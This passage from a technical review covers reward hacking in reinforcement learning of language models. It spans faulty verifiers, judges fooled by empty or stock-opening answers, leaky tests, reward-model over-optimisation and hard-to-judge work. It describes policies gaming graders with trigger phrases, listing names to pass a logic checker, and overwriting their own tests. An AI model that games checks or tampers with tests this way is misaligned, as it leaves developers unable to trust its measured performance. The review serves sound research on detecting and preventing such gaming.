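Doing the arithmetic honestly earns a reward of about 0.2 at first and can reach about 0.9. That never exceeds a reward of 1, but it eventually exceeds 0.8 and exceeds 0.5 fairly early. Qwen's run at 80% started to collapse before it recovered. Gupta and Joshi instead say that the 50% trigger's conditional advantage was too low to exploit. But conditional advantage depends only on the accurate rewards, so it doesn't change with how often the faulty verifier gives a reward.

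Whether a trigger is dangerous also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during its run, so the same faulty verifier did not harm it. But the rule that accepts close answers made this model collapse unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%, while the two base models only reached a plateau. Other triggers are hard for any model to hit. When the verifier accepted every answer of a certain length, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The most harmful length interval was around 300 tokens, about the length the models' answers reached anyway.

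### Rejected answers and how models avoid them

Systematic false negatives, by contrast, become less common during training. If a verifier rejects right answers that contain a certain formatting mark, right answers without it still earn a reward of 1, so training makes both the mark and the errors rarer. Models trained with this verifier finished within half a point of those trained with the accurate one.

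A model can learn to earn rewards even from a verifier that initially rejects nearly all its answers. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at the start meant almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual, though after a longer delay. OLMo instead inserted repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misidentify the language.

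These models learned the arithmetic, but neither would satisfy someone who wanted answers in plain English. For a model to learn despite false negatives, the verifier must also still reward some right answers. If it rejects every answer to every question in some subject, the model can't learn from those questions.

Real verifiers may have both kinds of error, and their combined effect can be hard to predict. In one experiment, the verifier rejected answers in English and accepted answers containing "Certainly", with the rejection rule taking priority. This only delayed Qwen's training, because a model that writes in Chinese rarely says "Certainly", but OLMo collapsed completely.

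### Judges that accept empty answers

Comparing an answer with a reference is a simple task, but a judge model can still make errors that a policy learns to trigger. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and most consisted only of a stock opening of the kind that normally comes before a solution, but the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs ended up as the same phrase.

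Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such non-answers on a range of judges, using questions from five datasets. Some were stock openings and others were just punctuation or a blank space. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give:

| Judge | Non-answers accepted, average | Non-answers accepted, worst case | Agreement with people |
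|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted non-answers over four times as often. Tests on ordinary answers didn't reveal this weakness, nor did they reveal the one in Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, which a policy fooled with a single bracket. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer non-answers than those with 32 and 72 billion.

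These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better on this list, but a policy in training can also find errors that aren't on it. In a later study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed when trained against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Most of the collapsed runs settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. The other five runs used the same judge, with the same weakness, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on what the policy happens to sample early on.

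### A logic checker that tests only the labels

A grader can make exploitable errors even if it isn't a language model. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), the grader is a program that checks logical rules. The model reads facts about toy trains, such as the colours of their cars, along with whether each train goes east or west. It has to write a rule that explains the difference, for example that trains with a red car go east. The grader runs the rule and tests whether it gives the right direction for every train.

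A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. Some models made the list look like a rule by naming one particular car from each eastbound train.

To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and run the model's rule again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and one by this stricter checker. In the run rewarded by the original checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's score kept rising while the stricter checker's levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run rewarded by the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

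They also tested released models on 1,000 of these puzzles. GPT-5 nano used the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest, while the full GPT-5 used it on only one. GPT-5 mini never used it at low reasoning effort, but used it on 59 of the hardest puzzles at high effort. They found no use of the shortcut by models that, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, had not been through RLVR.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the two training runs, because the models differ in many other ways and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR didn't use the shortcut either. OLMo-3.1, a version of the larger OLMo-3 model that had more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times.

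### Leaky tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found that naturally occurring systematic false positives did very little damage to training. The study used programming problems from MBPP, whose tests accept many wrong programs. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, as the reward, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task instead. The groups were otherwise identical. Each had five runs of 400 steps, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 tasks.

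The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stricter ones. But on tasks the models hadn't trained on, the runs with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The share of rewards that went to programs failing the extra tests didn't measurably grow during training. It also didn't measurably grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although for one of them a rise of about four points could easily have gone unnoticed.

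The models were already writing the wrong programs before training. Zhang sampled programs from untrained models and kept only those that passed the original tests. Among these, most of the typical wrong outputs appeared at least as often as they did in training. The tests failed to filter these programs out, but training didn't teach the model to write more of them.

When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reward, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one over the right one. The update does favour wrong programs when they are the only ones in the group that pass, which happened in about 12% of the groups where any program passed.

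Those groups might have been enough to do damage if their wrong programs had something in common. "Certainly" earns a reward on every sum, so the model learns the same habit from thousands of prompts. A program that mishandles negative numbers might pass the tests for one task and fail those for the next, so the model has no general habit to learn. In the most common type of error that Zhang found, all 55 wrong programs were different.

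*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of false positives. In one, training is robust to them and any cheating comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies cheating. The paper's full title suggests that sharing between prompts can both suppress and amplify cheating, which fits the contrast between Zhang's tests and the "Certainly" rule.

Even small models working on short problems can learn cheats that work on any task. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could overwrite the tests used to grade them. Two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also fine-tuned six models on another model's worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the cheat. Two of the six, both Qwen models, started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated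 even after the fine-tuning.

Zhang's result is therefore reassuring about only one kind of leaky test, at one scale. A larger model or a longer run might find a trick that works on many tasks at once. On the held-out tasks whose own tests leaked, Qwen improved 1.6 points less when trained with the original tests, which hints at some harm, but one of the other two models showed the opposite.

### How well the remedies work

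Only seven of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi survey tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each covered a single task or a few models. Many other defences have been tested only on fixed sets of outputs, where the policy can't find new triggers through training.

**Repairing the tests.** Zhang shows that developers can use little compute to find leaky tests, which pass incorrect programs, before training. For each task, the audit samples 16 programs from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. These counts closely predicted which tasks gave the most wrong rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewards went to programs that failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst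 test suites removes about half of these wrong rewards. Replacing all the tests improved held-out accuracy by only 0.20 points, so the main benefit here is a more trustworthy training reward.

Helff and colleagues' renaming check worked much better by that standard because it removed an error that the model was exploiting. But the check only works for puzzles in which the names don't matter.

To make judges harder to fool, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them on 160,000 ordinary verdicts plus 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence, which they labelled as wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of non-answers on average and 2.9% at worst, in a test using ten non-answers that were not in its training data. It also agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. But the researchers did not report training a policy against the new judges, so the test doesn't show whether a policy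 would find other ways to fool them.

Gupta and Joshi tested this in their study with the ten maths runs. They searched for outputs that fooled their judge, then fine-tuned it to reject them. They report that the average number of false positives in a run then fell from 655 to 42, and that the new judge prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A fresh search still found outputs that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policy in these runs therefore missed weaknesses that a dedicated search could find, and a stronger policy might find them.

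Changing the judge's instructions is easier but less reliable. Zhao and colleagues left out the question and gave the judge only the answer and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B had accepted 87.6% of non-answers on school maths, and this fell to 0%. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Prompting the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts made Qwen2.5-7B worse, raising its average acceptance rate for non-answers from 12.6% to 40.4%.

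**Changing the update.** Another approach leaves the grader unchanged and reduces the reward for outputs that look like cheating. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity that correlated with taking shortcuts, and lowered the advantage of rollouts that showed it strongly. The share of rollouts in which the model tampered with its grader fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, while its success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

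Moya and colleagues instead have someone check a sample of the outputs and use the results to correct the update. They derive conditions under which this reduces cheating and improves correctness, and it did both in their experiments. Those experiments used contextual bandits, in which a learner makes a single choice in each situation, so the method still needs to be tested on language models.

**Using a trusted grader some of the time.** Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty verifier and the accurate one. For the errors that had caused a plateau, using the accurate verifier on one step in ten mostly turned the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, this slowed the collapse only a little, and they had to use the accurate verifier on every second step to prevent it.

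In most of these runs, the model kept including the trigger but also learned to get the answer right, which satisfies both verifiers. The faulty verifier then accepts every response and produces no update, so all further learning comes from the steps that use the accurate verifier. If that is one step in ten, only 50 steps out of 500 use it. A developer who noticed this could save most of the remaining computation by dropping the faulty verifier.

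## Learned reward models: accuracy, spread and over-optimisation

A verifier's designer chooses its scores, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The size of a reward model's scores depends instead on how consistently people preferred some answers to others, so mistakes in their comparisons can change the size of the rewards as well as their accuracy.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

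$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If people choose *a* 90% of the time, the best fit is a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. A 75% preference gives a gap of 1.10, and a 99% preference gives 4.60.

The gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer an answer, not how much better it is. If almost everyone rejects an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, that mistake may cost 4.6 points. A dangerous factual error that most people overlook may cost 0.4. (The section "Rewarding work that is hard to judge" covers why people overlook such things.)

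The data can fix the scale of the scores only if people sometimes disagree. If they always agreed, a larger gap between scores would always fit the data better, and the size of the scores would depend on when training stopped.

### What flipped labels do to the scores

Suppose people truly prefer an answer 90% of the time, but careless annotators record the opposite choice in 20% of comparisons. The answer then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The same arithmetic for other preferences gives:

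| True preference | True gap | Recorded preference | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

The better answer still scores higher in every row, so with enough comparisons the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. But the smaller gaps weaken the reward relative to a KL penalty. As shown earlier, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds by exp(Δ/β). With a β of 0.5, the true gap of 2.20 would multiply the odds of the better answer by 81, but the fitted gap of 1.05 multiplies them by only 8.1. The developer would have to cut β to about 0.24 to get the original policy back, so an unchanged penalty is about twice as strong, relative to the reward, as the developer intended.

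The noise also shrinks large gaps more than small ones. It divides the smallest gap in the table by 1.7 and the largest by 3.4, and no recorded preference can exceed 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. GRPO divides by the group's spread, which would cancel a uniform shrinkage but can't restore the lost difference between a strong preference and an overwhelming one.

### Why similar scores slow learning

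Even a reward model trained on perfect labels can teach a policy very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's likely answers. A group of rollouts with identical rewards produces no update.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proved that the gradient for a single prompt can be no larger than a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If σ is 1,000 times smaller, the limit is 100 times lower. Optimisers such as Adam don't correct for these small gradients, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, not each prompt's share of it.

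They looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the model's rewards before fine-tuning were low and hardly varied. In NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage, the model often continued the text instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs on those prompts were about equally bad. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these low-spread prompts less than on others, with a correlation of 0.48 between a prompt's initial reward spread and how much its average reward changed. With supervised fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.05.

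Razin and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning struggles on prompts with little initial spread in reward only because the model never samples a good answer. They used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on these prompts in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning learned them quickly. In a simplified model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as one over the square of the standard deviation, while the time for supervised fine-tuning grows only with the logarithm of one over the standard deviation. Ignoring constants, a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 10,000 for reinforcement learning and 4.6 for supervised fine-tuning.

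On NarrativeQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and adding a bonus for randomness each gave lower rewards, but supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the average to 0.54. Fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled examples, for 40% of the usual steps, was enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with full fine-tuning. A few good examples can make the model's answers different enough to receive different rewards.

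### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The accuracy of a reward model is the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly, which doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write an excellent, a fair or a bad answer. Reward model A scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so it ranks every pair correctly. Reward model B scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, so it wrongly ranks the bad answer above the fair one. The excellent answer has an advantage of 0.01 with A and 0.63 with B. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, B therefore pushes up the probability of the excellent answer 63 times as strongly as A does, although B is less accurate.

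In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows the whole course of training. It makes the gradient small at the start and also keeps it from growing quickly. The time needed to raise either the true or the measured reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times lower means at least ten times the training. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast, provided it gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else.

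Multiplying reward model A's scores by 50 would fix the example, but one multiplier can't fix every case. A reward model might give widely spaced scores to answers in general but nearly equal scores to the answers one policy writes, while still separating another policy's answers well. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy being trained.

To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They also trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the comparisons used the policy's own answers and how many came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Another version of the true reward kept its ranking but squeezed the scores together. These are the figures for some of them, after putting all the scores on the same overall scale:

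| Reward | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

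The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an inaccurate reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With more training, the policies trained on reward models stopped improving sooner, and some got worse.

After one pass, the gain in true reward on UltraFeedback correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful, as they acknowledge.

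They also trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the best policy depended on which model was being trained. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but this didn't lead to a higher true reward. So variance affects how fast training changes the policy, and accuracy affects whether those changes improve it.

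The theorems cover training that doesn't divide by the spread of the group's scores. GRPO, which does, would cancel out a uniform shrinking of the scores, as in reward model A, but would also amplify any noise in them. The result that different policies need different reward models also held with GRPO.

### What accuracy benchmarks predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. This makes more sense for best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, than for reinforcement learning. Best-of-*n* depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

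*RewardBench 2* (2025), one such benchmark, draws the same distinction. Its scores were a good guide to performance in best-of-*n* sampling, but in reinforcement learning a high score was necessary but not sufficient for good results. The paper advises developers to adapt the training recipe of a top reward model to their own policy, instead of just downloading the model.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar result at Nvidia, where reward models with higher benchmark scores were generally better but did not always produce better policies. Size was a better guide in this case. A policy trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model did about 3% better on a mathematics competition than one trained with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the length of its answers was more stable. With the smaller reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers.

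*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The two had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and the researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The measured reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while the other's average score collapsed.

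*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared several benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the rankings by training results. For PPO, the rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They were also low for best-of-*n* sampling, at 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26. The study used answers tailored to individual users, which a reward model that is accurate about the average person may judge poorly. Together, the four studies indicate that a benchmark can rule out a bad reward model, but a short training run checked by a trusted grader is a much better test of a promising one.

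### When a higher score means a worse answer

A policy trained against a reward model for long enough often gets worse while its score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge policies throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of them. They could then train a policy on a proxy's scores and use the gold model to check its answers at any stage.

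The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score during reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. By this formula, the gold score peaks when *d* is exp(*a*/*b* − 1), and the whole gain has disappeared by the time *d* is 2.7 times larger. For best-of-*n* sampling, the curve was *d*(*a* − *bd*), which loses the whole gain at twice the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose that formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

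The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With larger proxies, *b* was smaller and *a* hardly changed in reinforcement learning, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

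Making the policy larger had less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving away earlier, much like ending the run sooner. The paper warns that this result may depend on its training settings.

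Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy rewards length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, the gold score would on average rise half as much as the proxy's, rather than fall.

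Over-optimisation also occurs when developers train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same shape of curve for these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

### How far more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the gold-model design to work out how the amount of data limits the gain. In their theory, improving a policy is like picking the best of many random draws using comparisons between them. The expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of σ, the gain in true reward is at most

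$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

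They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score at each dataset size closely followed the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an *R*² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.990 for log *M* itself and 0.571 for a straight line in *M*. The data for that proxy barely distinguish the first two fits, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the theoretical limit by only 37%.

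The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, compared with 20% in the earlier example. They drew the noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, which mostly changes the outcome between answers of nearly equal quality. The fitting method assumes this kind of disagreement, so it does not shrink the gaps as careless annotators' errors do. They tested best-of-*n* sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates training with a KL penalty. They did not train any policies, and a real run may reach its limit sooner.

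### Rare answers with enormous scores

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can score accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

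The important feature of the distribution is its tail, or how quickly very high scores become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail, so a score 10 standard deviations above the mean practically never happens. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of higher scores falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme scores are still rare but less so.

Take a starting policy whose answers score above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, which is a heavy tail, and another whose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In each case, suppose training raises the share of answers scoring above *t* to 1/*t* and leaves the relative frequencies of all other answers alone. This adds between 1 and 1.5 to the average score in every row below, but the KL divergence it requires is very different:

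| *t* | New share of answers above *t* | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 500 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain for a smaller and smaller penalty by producing more extreme answers less often. In the last row, 99.9% of its answers are as good or bad as they were before training. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy has gained reward without improving, and the penalty stays small. With the normal distribution, the same strategy incurs too large a penalty to be worthwhile.

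Training may never find such a policy, even if one exists. In the last row, the starting policy would write an answer scoring above 1,000 once in a billion attempts, or about once in two million steps at 512 rollouts per step. Kwa and colleagues also note that such policies are one of several ways to earn a high penalised reward.

The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. They also searched for strings of tokens that this reward model would overrate. Using the best string they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. They tested only two reward models and searched only a tiny share of possible strings, so other reward models could still have heavy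 tails.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit (assuming that the true reward has no upper bound). This seems to contradict the falling curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, probably because real errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers that the model happens to overestimate, and selecting more strongly for high scores keeps favouring those answers. Light tails therefore rule out one way for the KL penalty to fail, but not ordinary over-optimisation.

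### Bounding the scores

Capping rewards at 1 prevents a rare answer from earning an enormous reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes rewarding each of the policy's answers with the probability that someone would prefer it to a reference answer. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the two answers' scores into this probability, which is averaged over several references for stability.

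Raising an answer's lead over the reference from 0 to 2 points increases this reward from 0.50 to 0.88. Raising it from 4 to 6 points increases the reward only from 0.982 to 0.998, about a 25th as much. The policy therefore gains little from reaching extreme scores, which are often the least reliable.

Razin and colleagues' theorem implies that bounding the reward slows learning once nearly all the policy's answers beat the references, because the answers' rewards are then close together. This may be useful if the remaining differences are mostly reward-model errors, but if they reflect real differences in quality, the policy learns less from them. Bounding also works as intended only if the training method preserves the size of the differences, and GRPO partly undoes the bound by dividing by the group's spread. If two rollouts score 4 points above the reference and two score 6 points above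 it, their advantages are −1 and +1 with or without the bound.

Clipping rewards can also remove information that the developer wants. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Real profits and losses have heavy tails, and an agent whose rewards are clipped has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a moderate one.

### Combining several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models cancels errors that they make independently. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses this to explain why these ensembles help. If the average is close to the true reward on the starting policy's answers, a policy trained on the average will also score well on the true reward. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles also help because they are less likely than a single reward model to give all of a policy's answers the same score.

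But averaging reward models can't cancel errors that they share, and a policy will tend to exploit whatever errors remain. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared by all the models and half independent. Averaging four models reduces the variance to 0.625, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier work in which conservative ways of combining reward models' scores, which give a lower reward when the scores differ, substantially reduced over-optimisation. The benefit was clearest with noisy labels. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Even with separate pretraining, all the members made some of the same errors.

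In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned school maths from the judgements of several language models instead of an answer key. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as also happened with one evaluator, because the model had found wrong answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

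Pretraining each reward model separately takes a lot of computation, so developers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in the last layer or in small added sets of weights. It also describes averaging the weights of several reward models into one. The results on pretraining suggest that sharing a network makes the members more likely to make the same errors.

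### Collecting new comparisons

As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones people compared. Developers can collect comparisons of the new answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the effect of covering the same total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each. The gold score would be *b d* ln *k* higher than with a single reward model. At the distance where the gold score peaks with a single reward model, four stages would give about 2.4 times the gain of one.

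That figure is probably too optimistic. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. It also relies on the formula at short distances, where the curve becomes infinitely steep and Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds. New comparisons also don't reduce the part of the gap between proxy and gold scores that comes from ordinary noise.

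Experiments by Razin and colleagues give more direct evidence for part of the idea. Training reward models on comparisons of the policy's own answers, instead of UltraFeedback comparisons, raised their accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. Policies learned poorly from reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's answers, and these reward models tended to cause over-optimisation. The researchers collected comparisons only once, from the starting policy, so their results don't show how often a developer should collect new ones.

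In 2022, Gleave and Irving tried asking people about the answers on which an ensemble disagreed most. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, this worked no better than choosing answers at random.

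## Rewarding work that is hard to judge

A reward model learns from human judgements, so more comparisons or a larger ensemble won't help much if people can't tell which answer is better.

Some work, such as a eulogy or a business plan, is hard to judge because it has no reference answer. Sometimes experts disagree about quality, as when one doctor finds a reply to a patient sensibly cautious and another finds it alarmist. Checking other work takes too long or requires rare expertise. A specialist might spend days checking a long proof, while a single training step may need hundreds of scores. Some work can't be judged until its results arrive. A developer who wants to reward a research plan before anyone has carried it out has to base the reward on a prediction of how well the plan will work.

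If experts disagree at random, their disagreements partly cancel out over many rollouts. But graders who lack time or expertise tend to overlook the same kinds of mistakes, and a policy can learn to make those mistakes.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

Developers often break such work down into a list of yes-or-no criteria, called a rubric. A judge model decides whether each criterion holds for an answer, and the training code combines the verdicts into one reward. Here is a made-up rubric for the question "My four-year-old has a temperature of 39°C. What should I do?", with correct verdicts on two answers:

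| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that call for urgent care | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains that the dose of fever medicine depends on weight | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests plenty of fluids | 2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests aspirin, which is unsafe for children | −5 | No | No |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the usual formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Counting every weight as positive, the reward is the sum of the weights for the desirable properties an answer has and the undesirable properties it avoids, divided by the total of all the weights. Answer A scores (5 + 3 + 5)/15, or 0.87, and answer B scores (3 + 2 + 5)/15, or 0.67.

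Suppose answer B also tells the parent to see a doctor "if you are worried", and the judge accepts this as a list of warning signs. B's reward rises to 1 because the judge has applied a criterion wrongly. Now suppose answer A adds the false claim that a fever of 39°C damages the brain. No criterion covers this, so A's reward stays at 0.87 even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. The error is in the rubric, which doesn't measure what the developer wants.

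Both faults make the measured reward too high, and they look the same on a plot of the reward. A more accurate judge would correct B's score but not A's. The weights also determine how much a wrong verdict changes the reward. A mistake about the warning signs changes it by 0.33, and one about fluids changes it by 0.13.

### How reliably people judge

Human graders often disagree even about whether a response meets a single criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models with human graders on medical and science rubrics. The models scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria a response meets and those it doesn't. According to the paper, human graders agree with each other about this well on two sets of expert rubrics.

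People can also agree and be wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked computer science and engineering students whether programs were correct. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with whether the programs were actually correct (0.49), which suggests that they shared some mistakes.

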